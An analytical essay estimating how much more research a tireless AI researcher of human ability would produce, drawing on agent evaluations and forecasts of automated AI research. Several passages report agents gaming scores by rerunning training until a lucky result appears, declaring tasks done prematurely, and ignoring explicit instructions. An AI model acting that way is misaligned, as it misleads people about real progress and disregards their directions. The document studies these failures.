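This comparison treats research as a quantity, so it works better for routine papers than for breakthroughs. A thousand hours from an average mathematician may never produce the idea that an exceptional one has in an afternoon. The Olympiad results somewhat support this, because talent made far more difference to the chance of winning a Fields Medal than to the number of publications.

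A machine would also have a smaller advantage over a more devoted researcher. If a professor does 6.2 hours more research a week than the average, like the top academics in Kwiek's survey, a machine could work less than seven times as many hours, rather than nine times as many. If that professor also concentrates unusually well, the machine's advantage from perfect focus is smaller too.

A researcher's publication list is a poor basis for choosing whom to compare a machine with. A cardiologist who publishes 80 papers a year as head of a large department may have written only a few of them. A machine that always worked as well as the cardiologist does in their best hour would not produce 80 papers a year unless it also had the department's staff, patients and data.

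## Whether AI systems sustain effort, and what sustained effort achieves

AI systems need no sleep, so one that did research around the clock would work about nine times as many research hours a week as a professor. Those hours would count in full only if the work in the hundredth hour were about as good as in the first. Sustained effort also requires staying on the assigned problem, keeping track of what the project has already established, and continuing to improve a first attempt, all of which are harder than running without a break.

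The systems that people test on long projects are *agents*, which are language models connected to software that lets them run programs, read files and act on the results. An agent can work for days without a person typing anything.

### What takes the place of fatigue

An agent's working memory is its *context*, the text the model reads before it writes more. This includes the instructions, the model's earlier reasoning and the results of its experiments. The context has a maximum length, which a project lasting several days will exceed. The software then has to delete the oldest text or replace it with a summary, and either way the agent loses details.

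An AI model that loses its earlier reasoning can seem less able than it is. MINT's *Evaluations and Measurement* (2026) describes tests of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol on ARC, a benchmark of unfamiliar puzzles. The official software deleted the model's private reasoning after every action and eventually dropped older actions too. With software that kept the reasoning and condensed old material, the model's score rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, and it wrote a sixth as much text.

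When Anthropic first had a team of agents write a computer-checkable proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, the agents also soon lost track of the project's state and stopped working together effectively, according to the company's *Formalizing Fermat's Last Theorem*. The project succeeded after the agents moved to a platform called Prove2Me, which keeps a map of which theorems depend on which, so an agent could look up what to prove next instead of relying on memory.

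Mistakes also accumulate. If each step of an argument has a 1% chance of containing an unnoticed error, a chain of 100 steps is sound 37% of the time, and a chain of 1,000 steps is sound about once in 23,000 attempts. People's mistakes accumulate in the same way, but someone who rereads last week's work comes to it fairly fresh. An agent's earlier conclusions stay in its context and influence what it does next, so one hasty experiment can lead it to dismiss a good idea for the rest of the run.

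Many agents also stop long before they have to. METR (2026), a research organisation that tests what AI systems can do, had its software nudge agents to continue because they often declare a task complete without trying very hard. This resembles low motivation more than tiredness, and sometimes encouragement is enough to fix it. Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) describes an attempt to improve attacks on a famous cipher. The first runs ended with messages that the task was too hard. A researcher replied that models tend not to try because they think such problems are impossible. The agent then rewrote its own setup to search for new ideas, and found some.

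Telling AI agents to sustain effort doesn't always work. Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, told two agents to spend a minimum amount of time exploring before committing to an approach. One planned 42 hours of exploration but stopped after five.

### Performance against time and money

In 2024, METR compared AI agents with human experts on RE-Bench, a set of seven machine-learning research problems. The agents did better when time was short, but the experts gained more from extra hours and overtook them.

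METR's 2026 experiment used the NanoGPT speedrun, a public contest to train a small language model to a fixed standard as fast as possible. Contributors had cut the time from about 45 minutes to under two minutes. METR started six AI models from a recent record of about 86 seconds and gave each up to $10,000 for model use and experiments over five days. METR then re-tested the programs they produced.

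Re-tests showed that the apparent progress of two older models, GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1, came only from picking out lucky runs. Newer models kept improving as spending rose into the thousands of dollars, and each doubling of spending added roughly the same speed-up. Claude Opus 4.8 ended with a speed-up of about 1.5% over the starting point, and GPT-5.5 with about 1%.

The newer models therefore no longer stall early, but their returns still diminish quickly. If every doubling of spending adds the same gain, going from $2,000 to $4,000 adds only as much as going from $1,000 to $2,000, and the exponent *b* falls as spending grows. If the first gains came at $100, *b* would be about 0.43 at $1,000 and 0.22 at $10,000. The plausible range for human researchers' hours is 0.4 to 0.9. This comparison is rough, because experiments made up about 70% to 90% of the agents' costs and METR thinks its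 software ran too many of them.

METR estimated that people working on the same problem need about 16 hours, or $2,500 of labour, for each 1% improvement. It based this on interviews with two prolific contributors and an AI model's estimates of the work behind other records. The cost seems to have stayed about the same even as the training time halved. At this rate, $10,000 of labour would buy an improvement of about 4%, well over twice what the best agent achieved.

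METR calls the budget at which an agent and a person achieve the same improvement the agent's *expenditure horizon*. It was about $3,300 for Opus 4.8 and $2,300 for GPT-5.5. But the estimate for people is very uncertain, and if they could achieve a 1% improvement for only $1,000, both horizons would fall below $200.

The agents were busy the whole time. GPT-5.5 produced about 650 variants of its program, mostly by changing the same few settings. The contest's maintainer judged about 70% of the two best models' ideas worth adopting but described the changes as "mostly fiddling with knobs". Human contributors more often made changes that would help with other models too.

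An agent that stops improving may have reached the limit of its ability, or that run may have got stuck. Restarting the agent helps distinguish the two, because a restart doesn't increase the model's ability. *Fork-and-Flush* (Papailiopoulos, 2026) tested restarts on 13 long research and engineering tasks, with some runs lasting several days. Independent runs of the same agent on the same task often levelled off at very different scores, and considerable extra computing did not close the gap.

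The method periodically copies an agent into several parallel runs. Each copy keeps the accumulated files but starts with an empty conversation. After a fixed time, the agent continues from whichever copy has the highest score. With the same total computing power, the method scored 66% higher on average than a single long run and 44% higher than the best of several independent runs.

Those figures imply that the best of several independent runs beat one long run by only about 15% (1.66 / 1.44 = 1.15). Most of the gain therefore came from repeatedly restarting and selecting, and the agents had more ability than a single long run showed.

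Agents have also started to improve with practice. In July 2026, Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* reported little evidence that models learned from repeatedly playing a complex board game, *Earthborne Rangers*. Within five months, Gemini 4 Neon, Gemini 4 Carbon and Claude Fable 5.2 were improving substantially over ten games, according to Ou's *AI can now learn from practice almost as much as humans*.

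METR's spending curves may go out of date just as fast. Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 already have several successors. In November, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) reported in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that the abilities that matter for AI research are also becoming harder to measure.

### Long efforts that succeeded

Dozens of AI agents took 11 days to write a proof of Fermat's Last Theorem in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every logical step. People had expected the job to take years. Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat's Last Theorem in Lean* dates the run to 7–17 August 2026. The agents wrote 13 million lines, and the final proof used 29,500 intermediate theorems. Human mathematical input was limited to occasional instructions about what to do next.

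The agents followed a published version of the proof that Andrew Wiles completed in the 1990s, so they didn't have to discover it. Their speed came from their number as well as their stamina. If "dozens" means 36 agents, their 11 days of work add up to 396 agent-days, so a single agent working day and night would have needed more than a year, even if it could have kept track of everything.

The company Axiom Math announced an even larger project in October 2026, in *Formalizing the Enormous Theorem*. Its staff directed dozens of agents to produce a computer-checked version of the classification of finite simple groups, which lists the basic building blocks of all finite symmetries. According to Scientific American (2015), the human proof takes up 10,000 to 15,000 pages across hundreds of articles by more than 100 authors. The agents took 24 days and found mostly minor errors in the published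 arguments.

Sustained effort has also produced new results. HAWK, a candidate for an American standard for digital signatures that quantum computers can't forge, had survived two years of expert review. Claude Mythos Preview, working with one researcher, took about 60 hours and $100,000 to find an attack that effectively halves HAWK's key strength. For a small version of HAWK, the attack cut the expected work of recovering a key by a factor of about 67 million, from 2^64 steps to 2^38.

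The attack nearly failed because of a hasty judgment. Anthropic reports that the first of two agents to look into the key idea rejected it as infeasible, but the second found a way to make it work, and after exchanging messages both agreed that the attack was effective. A single agent, however tireless, might have dropped the idea and spent the remaining hours on something worse. The attack also didn't require fundamentally new mathematics. It extends well-known tools, according to the cryptography blog post *Some notes about Anthropic's new results* (2026).

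### Long efforts that fell short

*Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) describes a test in which Epoch AI, a research group that studies AI progress, gave two models a research problem that people had recently solved. GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5 each had 3,000 hours of GPU time, worth thousands of dollars, to invent a method for improving a trained language model. Epoch compared their methods with Self-Distillation Policy Optimization (SDPO), in which a model learns from its mistakes. Neither model had seen the SDPO paper.

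On a generous reading, GPT-5.6 Sol achieved 35% of SDPO's gain, but its method made training much slower, and accounting for that lowered the figure to 15%. Epoch put Fable 5's gain at 2%, which is effectively no improvement. Once they stopped making progress, both models repeated nearly identical training runs until a run scored better by chance. Fable 5 described its reruns as "purely to fish for better checkpoints".

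Two newer models fell short of the SDPO paper's result, even though they had probably seen the paper in training. One of them, Claude Fable 5.1, tried to implement SDPO but gave up after several disappointing experiments, although the method was known to work.

Kirgis and colleagues gave two agents research tasks with no score to improve. Each agent received the central question of an unpublished machine-learning paper, six days, $3,000 for model use and extra money for experiments. One question was about the personas that language models adopt, and the other was about detecting when new data differ from a model's training data. The original authors then graded the agents' papers from 1 to 6, as they would conference submissions.

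The papers scored 2 and 1, both clear rejections. The agents did all the engineering themselves, including repairing broken computing environments and running hundreds of experiments. They also began with hypotheses much like the authors' own. But within the first ten hours they dropped their most ambitious aims after small, weak tests, and they never fundamentally changed course afterwards. By contrast, Wiles spent a year trying to repair a gap in his first proof and succeeded with an approach he had discarded.

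Both agents finished with more than half of their model budget unspent. Their AI reviewing tool never recommended acceptance, even after as many as fifteen rounds of revision. It identified many of the faults that the human experts later raised, but the agents mostly responded by adding caveats. They also ignored explicit instructions, such as a limit on the paper's length.

Two papers are a very small sample. The graders also knew that AI had written the papers, and they had their own preferred answers. But a different model with different software reproduced nearly all of the failures on one of the questions, so the original software alone probably didn't cause them.

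More recent models show some of the same weaknesses. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) tested six models on tasks from Epoch's own work, and none met the standard Epoch expects of its employees. In research tasks, the models reused existing ideas and relied on their first attempts. The best model, Claude Fable 5.2, averaged 82%. Only weeks before, Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026) had reported in *We tried to automate Epoch* that the leaders in an earlier round averaged 65%.

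*A Society of 936 AI Scientists* (Maier, 2026) describes an experiment in which 936 agents from 35 laboratories wrote 936 studies over twelve weeks and reviewed one another's work. The agents produced few new ideas, but they checked results reliably when they could run the code, and in the first laboratory 20 of 62 agents publicly corrected their own claims.

### Whether the difference is checking

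One explanation for these results is that long effort helps when a system can check its progress. A reliable check catches an error before other work depends on it. If a computer verifies each theorem, the chance of an unnoticed mistake no longer compounds over thousands of steps. A check also shows an agent when it hasn't finished, and lets a new agent trust earlier work without knowing how it was done.

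| Project | Effort | How agents could check progress | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fermat's Last Theorem | 11 days, dozens of agents | Lean verified every step | Complete proof |
| Finite simple groups | 24 days, dozens of agents | A computer verified every step | Complete proof |
| HAWK | 60 hours, several agents | They could run the attack on a weakened version | New attack |
| Weakened AES cipher | About a week | They could test only parts of the attack | New attack |
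| Rival to SDPO | 3,000 GPU-hours per model | Noisy scores from training runs | 15% and 2% of the human gain |
| Two open-ended questions | Six days each | AI reviewers' opinions | Both papers rejected |

The AES project counts against this explanation, because long effort succeeded there without a full check. AES, the most widely used cipher of its kind, scrambles data in ten rounds. The project's first runs ended in messages about how hard the problem was, but Claude Mythos Preview eventually found an attack on a seven-round version that is 200 to 800 times faster than the previous best. Nobody can run the attack to check it fully, because it requires the victim to encrypt about 2^105 messages chosen by the attacker.

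The model could test parts of its reasoning by computer, which may be why its effort wasn't misdirected. A researcher also kept it going with three short messages over three days, telling it to stop looking for easy attacks, not to switch to another cipher, and to aim for findings that were hard to reach. The messages encouraged it to persist but contributed no cryptography. The main idea came three days after the work on seven rounds began.

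The SDPO test is the opposite exception, because the models could measure their progress but made almost none. A training score is a much poorer guide than a proof checker, because it varies by chance and gives little indication of what to try next. It can also reward the wrong activity, such as repeating a run until the score happens to rise. The company Prime Intellect ran agents on another training task with a measurable goal and likewise found that none produced a fundamentally new method.

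Checking is therefore probably most useful when each success is definite and permanent. A theorem stays proved, so ten thousand small successes can add up to a large one. Knowing that a training method scored badly, or that a paper is unconvincing, doesn't provide a better idea.

The projects differ in too many other ways to settle the matter. The proofs had a published route to follow, while the SDPO test and the two open-ended questions did not. The HAWK and AES attacks each cost about $100,000, over thirty times the model budget of either agent that tried to answer an open-ended question. The projects also used different models. Companies announce their successes but rarely their failures, so many long efforts on checkable problems may have achieved nothing and gone unreported.

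When AI systems can't check their own results, their extra hours of work give people more to check. The model took about a week to find and refine the AES attack, but two researchers needed nearly a month to become confident that it was correct. At that rate, if the model produced one such result a week, the same two people would fall about three weeks further behind with each one. They weren't cryptographers, so experts might have been faster.

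## An estimate of the advantage of a tireless researcher of human ability

A machine that matched a typical American professor's best hour, and worked at that level all week, would produce about five times as much research as the professor. Plausible inputs give anything from 2.5 to 15 times. These figures assume the machine's hundredth hour is as good as its first, but today's AI agents often don't sustain their performance on open-ended problems.

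### The calculation

A professor who works 50 hours a week spends only about 20 of them on research. A machine that did research for all 168 hours of the week would have 8.4 times as many research hours. It would produce 2.9 times as much research as the professor if the return to hours, *b*, is 0.5, 4.4 times as much if *b* is 0.7, and 8.4 times as much if *b* is 1.

The professor also spends some of those 20 hours distracted or tired. At the middle values for time on task (*f* = 0.75) and the quality of an hour (*q* = 0.85), 20 hours of research contain 20 × 0.75 × 0.85 = 12.75 focused hours. The machine works 168 hours, 13.2 times as many. With a *b* of 0.65, halfway between 0.4 and 0.9, its output is 13.2^0.65 ≈ 5.3 times the professor's.

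| | Low | Middle | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| Professor's research hours | 20 | 20 | 20 |
| Share of time on task, *f* | 0.9 | 0.75 | 0.6 |
| Quality of an hour, *q* | 0.95 | 0.85 | 0.7 |
| Professor's focused hours | 17.1 | 12.75 | 8.4 |
| Machine's hours ÷ professor's | 9.8 | 13.2 | 20 |
| Return to hours, *b* | 0.4 | 0.65 | 0.9 |
| **Machine's output ÷ professor's** | **2.5** | **5.3** | **15** |

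The low and high cases each put three inputs at the ends of their ranges at once, which is unlikely to be right. Changing one input at a time from the middle case shows which of them matter:

| Input changed | From | To | Machine's output ÷ professor's |
|---|---|---|---|
| Return to hours, *b* | 0.4 | 0.9 | 2.8 to 10.2 |
| Professor's research hours | 28 | 9 | 4.3 to 9.0 |
| Share of time on task, *f* | 0.9 | 0.6 | 4.7 to 6.2 |
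| Quality of an hour, *q* | 0.95 | 0.7 | 5.0 to 6.1 |

The estimate depends most on how much more researchers produce when they work longer hours. The evidence on this is also the weakest, since nobody has measured the same researchers' output as their working hours changed. Even perfect data on mind-wandering would barely narrow the estimate.

The middle figure of 5.3 is the product of four gains:

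- Working 168 hours rather than 50 multiplies output by 2.2.
- Spending all of those hours on research multiplies it by 1.8.
- Staying on task multiplies it by 1.2.
- Being rested multiplies it by 1.1.

A machine that got as distracted and tired as the professor but did research all week would therefore still produce four times as much. The second gain comes from not having to teach or sit on committees, so it has little to do with stamina.

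### Counting the same loss twice

Tired people's minds wander more, so some of the same lapses may lower both *f* and *q*. This double counting is a fairly small problem, because even if *f* already included the full effect of tiredness, and *q* should therefore be 1, the middle estimate would only fall from 5.3 to 4.8.

Tiredness may also have affected *b*, in the opposite direction. The top of the range for *b* comes from call-centre agents and factory workers, so it may include the effects of their fatigue. A machine that doesn't tire wouldn't have those effects, so including them would make the estimate too low.

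### Researchers who work longer

The advantage is smaller over people who have few duties besides research. If a company scientist does 40 hours of research a week and is as focused and rested as the professor, the machine would produce 3.4 times as much.

Some people who work on AI have even longer weeks. The newsletter The Pragmatic Engineer reports that more AI startups are adopting something like "996", which means working from 9am to 9pm, six days a week. One of them, Cognition, expects at least 80 hours. If someone there really does 80 hours of research a week and is tired enough to have a *q* of 0.7, the machine would have four times as many focused hours and produce about 2.5 times as much. A multiplier of 2.5 to 3.4 is therefore more suitable for forecasts of AI research than the one for professors.

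### Published multipliers

Forecasters have mostly put the advantage at a factor of three or four. Hanson gave one estimate when writing about brain emulations, and Shulman gave another in his interview with Patel. Ryan Greenblatt, chief scientist at the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, also gave one in an interview that 80,000 Hours recorded in February 2025. *Slow corporations as an intuition pump for AI R&D automation*, an essay by Greenblatt and Lifland, uses the same factor.

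| Source | Multiplier | Reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| Hanson | 2 to 3 | Short-lived copies cost money only while they work |
| Shulman | 4 | A machine can work a 168-hour week |
| Greenblatt | 3 | People work between a quarter and half of the time |
| Greenblatt and Lifland | 3 | Machines work 24 hours a day, seven days a week |

These figures agree because they rest on nearly the same arithmetic, so they don't confirm one another. They also measure working time or its cost, not output, so they should be compared with the 3.4 at the start of the calculation. With a *b* of 0.65, three to four times the hours would give 2.0 to 2.5 times the output.

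None of the four quantifies the benefit of better focus, though Shulman counts it as an advantage. Greenblatt mentions "diminishing returns on focus in hours" when discussing people who work half the time, but doesn't elaborate.

Larger published figures include advantages other than tirelessness. Shulman told Patel that a single AI chip running human-level software might do the work of 40 or more existing workers. Only a factor of four comes from longer hours. Much of the rest seems to come from matching the field's best people, since he notes that typical software engineers earn hundreds of thousands of dollars a year and the best earn millions.

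Greenblatt likewise multiplies his factor of three by five for faster thinking, by two for handing easy subtasks to a smaller, faster model, and by two for better coordination, which gives 60. He then reduces the number of copies, because the same chips can't run as many fast researchers as slow ones.

Some estimates include the advantage of longer hours without listing it separately. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (2026) estimates how many researchers an AI company's computers could replace. It starts from the roughly 10 trillion tokens (short pieces of text) that OpenAI could generate in a day. AI models produce about 500,000 tokens on research tasks lasting up to eight hours, which the paper treats as one researcher's working day. Dividing 10 trillion by 500,000 gives about 20 million researchers. The computers generate tokens day and night, so this number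 already includes their longer hours. The paper's range is 2 million to 200 million, so a factor of three for stamina would be well within its margin of error.

### A relay of people

People can also keep a project going around the clock by taking turns. Comparing the machine with a team working in shifts helps separate the value of more hours from the value of having one mind do all the work.

About four researchers as able as the professor, each working 40 hours a week with no other duties, could cover all 168 hours of the week. If they were as distracted and tired as the professor, and could pass on everything they knew at the end of each shift, they would produce four times as much as the professor does alone. The machine's figure of 5.3 times is only a third higher, because the machine is less distracted and tired.

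Real handovers take time. With eight-hour shifts, there are 21 handovers a week. If each took an hour, the relay would lose an eighth of its time, and its output would fall from 4.0 to about 3.7 times the professor's. Handovers would have to take up about two-thirds of every shift to halve the relay's output. So if researchers can write down what the next person needs to know, it makes little difference whether one mind does all the work.

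Handing work from one person to another loses more when the important knowledge is hard to write down. A biologist may suspect that a batch of cells looks wrong without being able to say why, and the person on the next shift will use them. In his interview with 80,000 Hours, Shulman describes a similar problem with childcare. Looking after a child at all hours takes a team of people, who each know the child less well and have trouble sharing what they know.

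Software companies have tried sending unfinished work to a team in another time zone at the end of each day. According to *An Initial Framework for Researching Follow the Sun Software*, the method's only benefit is to shorten a project, and companies use it when the customer needs the product quickly and doesn't mind the cost. Few companies have reported success with it.

Other research on software teams helps explain why. Espinosa and Carmel write that time differences tend to make coordination harder. *An Empirical Study of Global Software Development* (2001) found that work split between sites took much longer and needed more people than work at one site. Most of this evidence reflects distance as well as handovers, since people at different sites rarely meet. A relay in one laboratory, with half an hour of overlap between shifts, might do much better.

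A relay also has some advantages over a single mind. Someone new may notice a mistake that the previous person has stopped seeing, and different people have different ideas. Greenblatt and Lifland point out that AI researchers could match any individual human and still do worse than a group of people, because the AIs might all think alike. Some machines would also have handovers, since an agent that replaces its old notes with a summary loses details much as a relay does.

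Thirteen professors, each on a separate project, would produce thirteen times as much as one, since each would have their own budget and ideas. The machine has about as many focused hours as all thirteen, but the estimate gives it a single researcher's budget and ideas, so it produces only 5.3 times as much as one professor. If it could switch between thirteen promising projects, each with its own funding, its output would be closer to thirteen times the professor's.

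When many people work towards the same goal, by contrast, each extra person adds less. Greenblatt and Lifland assume that increasing an AI company's research staff from 4,000 to 200,000 would help only about as much as tripling it would if each extra person added just as much as those before (50^0.3 = 3.2). If the extra hours were as productive as the usual ones, working around the clock would help such a company nearly as much as having fifty times as many staff.

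### Why the estimate could be too high

If unavoidable duties, such as checking other researchers' findings, took up a fifth of the machine's week, the middle estimate would fall from 5.3 to 4.6.

Waiting for experiments could reduce this advantage much more. Suppose a chemist's experiment takes 22 hours, and reading the result and setting up the next one takes two. A chemist who comes in every weekday can run five experiments a week, while a machine in the same laboratory can run seven. The machine gets 1.4 times as much done, even though it has many more hours to think.

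It could use those hours to plan better experiments. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) argues that if physical experiments were the main limit, it would be worth devoting the equivalent of millions of years of human labour to designing the most useful ones and analysing the data in great detail. AI researchers could also get more out of existing data. This argument is about a huge population of AI researchers, but it applies to one machine too. The chemist's machine would have about 22 hours to think about each result. Its advantage would then depend on how much a better plan could improve the next experiment, which probably varies a lot between fields.

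Some ideas may need time away from work. At most 19% of the physicists' best daily ideas came while they were doing something unrelated to work. A machine with no substitute for that time might miss those ideas, which would lower the middle estimate to about 4.3. Accounting for the extra duties as well would lower the estimate to 3.7.

### Why the estimate could be too low

People lose time when they return to work they had set aside. A professor who does research in scattered two-hour blocks may spend the first twenty minutes of each remembering where the problem stood. Greenblatt and Lifland suggest that 50 years of uninterrupted time might be worth more than 50 times as much as one year, because the researcher would restart less often and switch between tasks less. They expect this effect to be weaker than the difference between having a week and having a year. If the effect is real, *b*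 could be higher than 0.65 for a machine that remembers everything it was doing.

The formula also holds ability fixed, but researchers improve with practice. In a year, the machine would do as many focused hours of research as the professor does in thirteen. If it learned from them as well as a person does, it would soon be better than the professor, though they started out equal. Epoch AI's *Parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity* suggests that AI systems could develop "research taste", a sense of which projects are worth doing, much faster than people.

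Persistence over several years could matter as much as hours. If a professor finishes only two of every three projects worth finishing, and the machine finishes all of them, its advantage rises from 5.3 to about 8. Nobody knows the real fraction, and today's AI agents often stop too early, so this gain applies to the machine as defined here, not to existing systems.

The estimate would also be higher for dull work, because people have done so little of it that the thousandth replication might be nearly as useful as the first. A *b* of 0.9 would then be reasonable, and the machine would produce about ten times as much as the professor.

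The comparison also leaves out the years before people become researchers and after they retire. Someone who starts independent research at 28, retires at 67 and dies at 79 does research for about half of their life. Over a whole lifetime, a machine that arrived fully trained and never retired would have about twice the advantage.

### Hours against brilliance

If professors at the 90th percentile are 29 times as productive as those at the 10th, and the logarithm of productivity follows a bell curve, a tireless machine with the median professor's ability would produce about as much as a professor at the 90th percentile. It would match the 76th percentile in the low case and the 98th in the high case.

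The 29-fold gap is probably an overestimate. If the true gap were tenfold, the middle case would put the machine at the 97th percentile. With a 29-fold gap, one professor in a thousand would be about 58 times as productive as the median, and working longer would not bring an average machine close to that level.

These rankings are misleading when a project depends on a single idea. Suppose that a brilliant mathematician has a 1 in 100 chance of finding the idea in any week, and an average one has a 1 in 10,000 chance. A machine with the average mathematician's ability and 13.2 times the focused hours would have a chance of about 1 in 760. The brilliant mathematician would still be nearly eight times as likely to find the idea.

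Brilliance may matter even more when resources for experiments are scarce. Inference Magazine's *How much economic growth from AI should we expect, how soon?* argues that AI companies are limited by computing power for experiments, and that running an AI researcher uses some of that power. It concludes that a company should run no copies of an AI researcher whose ideas are no better than the best human researcher's.

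That goes too far unless extra thinking is almost worthless. In his interview with 80,000 Hours, Greenblatt guessed that an automated company would use about a fifth of its computing power for algorithm research to run AI researchers, and the rest for experiments. Suppose output depends on computing power for experiments with an exponent of 0.6 and on research labour with an exponent of 0.4, values at the experiment-heavy end of the range for professors. Giving up a fifth of the computing power would then lower output by about 13%. The AI researchers would make up that loss if they increased the company's research labour by 40%, even if their ideas were no better than its staff's.

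But the magazine is right that more hours of ordinary thinking are a poor substitute for knowing which experiment to run. Greenblatt and Lifland also write that the quality of a company's best researchers matters more than the quality of its median researcher. Greenblatt thinks fully automating AI research would require systems about as good as Alec Radford, who is behind many of the field's most important advances.

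An operator may be able to trade hours for ability by letting an AI system think longer about each decision. The same chips could then do either many hours of average research or fewer hours of excellent research. An average human mathematician can't make this trade, because a week of extra thought doesn't make them brilliant. Greenblatt starts with the equivalent of about 100 million workers and ends with about a million at Radford's level, mostly because he expects to use much of the computing power to make each one better.

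## What the estimate changes in forecasts of automated research

An AI system that works around the clock uses three times as much computing power as one that works eight hours a day. A company that can pay for 24 hours of machine work a day gets the same amount of thinking from one system running all day as from three running for eight hours each. Stamina matters in a human researcher because an employer can't get the other 16 hours out of the same person. The company can make up for an AI system's idle hours by running another copy, so it is limited by the computing power it can afford. One system running all day still finishes sooner when the work can't be divided.

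The machine's advantage in focus remains even on a fixed budget. At the middle values for time on task and the quality of an hour, an hour of human research contains about 0.64 focused hours, so an hour of the machine's work is worth about 1.6 ordinary human hours at any time of day.

### Counting AI workers

Forecasters of automated AI research generally combine four quantities:

- how many AI workers the available chips can run
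- how much each one produces compared with a person
- how much effort they waste when many of them work on the same thing
- how far progress also depends on computing power for experiments

A forecaster can count a system's longer hours as more workers or as more work per worker, but not both. Suppose a company's chips can run 10,000 copies of a system at once. In a week those copies work 1.68 million hours, as many as 42,000 people working 40 hours each. A forecaster can describe this as 10,000 workers who each put in 4.2 times the usual hours, or as 42,000 ordinary workers. Multiplying 42,000 by 4.2 would count the extra hours twice and give about 176,000 workers.

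A forecast that adds a separate gain for AI's better focus can also count it twice. Many forecasters measure an AI system by whether it can do tasks that take a person eight hours. Those eight hours include the person's daydreaming and tiredness, so the comparison already includes the AI's advantage of having neither.

Compared with a company scientist who does 40 hours of research a week, a tireless machine has 6.6 times as many focused hours but produces only 3.4 times as much. This output multiplier already allows for diminishing returns and a fixed budget, so a model that makes its own allowance for scarce computing power would discount the same hours twice if it used 3.4. Such a model needs 6.6 instead, provided its worker count isn't already adjusted for hours or focus.

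### What published forecasts include

In *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson measure AI labour by the number of copies running rather than the hours worked. The paper was published by Forethought, a research organisation that studies the arrival of very capable AI. Training a system takes far more computing power than running it, so a company that has just trained one can use the same chips to run many copies. Forethought estimated that the number was probably hundreds of thousands in 2025 and expected it to reach many millions within a few years. If each copy matched a top human researcher, the company would then have the equivalent of millions of top researchers.

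That calculation has no explicit term for working hours. If "matched" means that a copy does as much per hour as a researcher, the calculation omits a factor of about four, which a forecaster could add without double counting. If "matched" means that a copy does as much per year, the calculation already includes that factor.

The ambiguity matters much less than another uncertainty in the same calculation. Forethought acknowledges that the first systems to automate AI research might have to think for thousands of seconds to do what an expert does in one. Ten million copies would then do the work of only a few thousand experts.

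The forecast based on OpenAI's daily token output already includes nights and weekends. It should also include most of the gain from focus, because it uses tasks that people were timed doing.

*AI 2027*, a scenario that Daniel Kokotajlo and colleagues published in April 2025, is harder to classify. At one point in the story, a fictional company runs 200,000 copies of a system, equivalent to 50,000 of the best human coders working at 30 times human speed. It is unclear whether the 30 compares calendar time, which would include nights and weekends, or only working hours. Either way, the copies do the work of at least 1.5 million coders, but the company's algorithms improve only four times as fast as before because of other bottlenecks. Another factor of four in coding labour would therefore not change the story much.

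The group's later AI Futures Model, from December 2025, uses a milestone at which AI can replace a company's entire coding staff. A system could reach that milestone partly by working longer hours than the staff, so a separate bonus for stamina would count those extra hours twice.

### Eight times the labour, the same computing power

If AI systems give a company eight times as much research labour but its computing power for experiments stays the same, how much faster it progresses depends on how well thinking can replace experiments.

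A common assumption is that the speed of progress is proportional to the square root of labour times computing power. With computing power fixed, eight times the labour then makes progress √8, or about 2.8, times as fast. More labour can increase the speed without limit, but each doubling of speed takes four times as much labour.

The gain is smaller if labour is a poor substitute for experiments. A project might take ten weeks, five for thinking and writing code and five for waiting while experiments run. Eight times the labour would cut the thinking and coding to about four and a half days, so the project would take 5.6 weeks and progress would be 1.8 times as fast. Even unlimited labour would leave five weeks of waiting, so progress could at most double.

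Economists describe the difference with the *elasticity of substitution*, which is the percentage by which a buyer shifts the mix of two inputs when their relative price changes by 1%. It is 1 for the square-root rule and 0.5 for the ten-week project. At 0, the inputs work only in fixed proportions, like left and right shoes. The general formula, when labour *L* and compute *C* have equal weights and the elasticity is *σ*, is

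*progress = (½L^ρ + ½C^ρ)^(1/ρ)*, where *ρ = (σ − 1)/σ*

With *σ* = 0.5, *ρ* is −1, and eight times the labour makes progress 2 / (1/8 + 1) ≈ 1.8 times as fast. As *σ* approaches 1, the formula becomes the square-root rule. The table shows the speed-up in progress with compute held fixed. The column for 32 times the labour applies if the eightfold workforce also works four times as long and the eightfold figure does not already include those extra hours.

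| Elasticity of substitution | 8 times the labour | 32 times | 900 times |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 (good substitutes) | 3.7 | 11 | 240 |
| 1 (square-root rule) | 2.8 | 5.7 | 30 |
| 0.5 (poor substitutes) | 1.8 | 1.9 | 2.0 |
| 0 (fixed proportions) | 1 | 1 | 1 |

The longer hours double the pace under the square-root rule, but add less than a tenth if labour and compute are poor substitutes.

### What AI researchers expect

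Most researchers at AI companies who considered a case like this expected the running time of experiments to be the main constraint. Forethought's *Could Advanced AI Accelerate the Pace of AI Progress?* (2025) reports interviews with five current or former employees of leading companies, held in March 2024. The interviewers asked them to imagine each employee replaced by 30 AI copies that had the same skills but thought 30 times as fast, providing 900 times as much labour. Computing power for experiments would keep growing at its usual rate, and the company would have extra chips to run the copies.

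| Researcher | Pace of AI progress | Gain from better-designed experiments |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.5 to 3 times as fast | 15% |
| 2 | About 3.3 times | Less than from removing all bugs (1.5 to 2 times) |
| 3 | 20 times | 2 to 4 times |
| 4 | 2.5 to 10 times | 2 to 5 times |
| 5 | 3 to 10 times | 10–15% |

The second column comes from each researcher's estimate of how long several years' worth of ordinary progress would take. The last column covers only the experimental part of a project.

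With 900 times the labour, an elasticity of 0.5 makes progress 2.0 times faster and an elasticity of 1 makes it 30 times faster. Most of these guesses fall between those two figures. The 900 does not include the copies' ability to work without breaks, so the guesses also suggest what stamina would add. Forethought summarises the answers as 2 to 20 times faster, which corresponds to exponents on labour of about 0.10 to 0.44. With those exponents, working four times as long would make progress another 15% to 84% faster.

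The interviewers spoke to only five researchers, whom they found through their own professional networks. They think the five researchers' views best represent those who expect fairly fast progress. The researchers stressed how unsure they were. Their answers also predate AI agents that can work for days.

### Whether cleverer experiments would help

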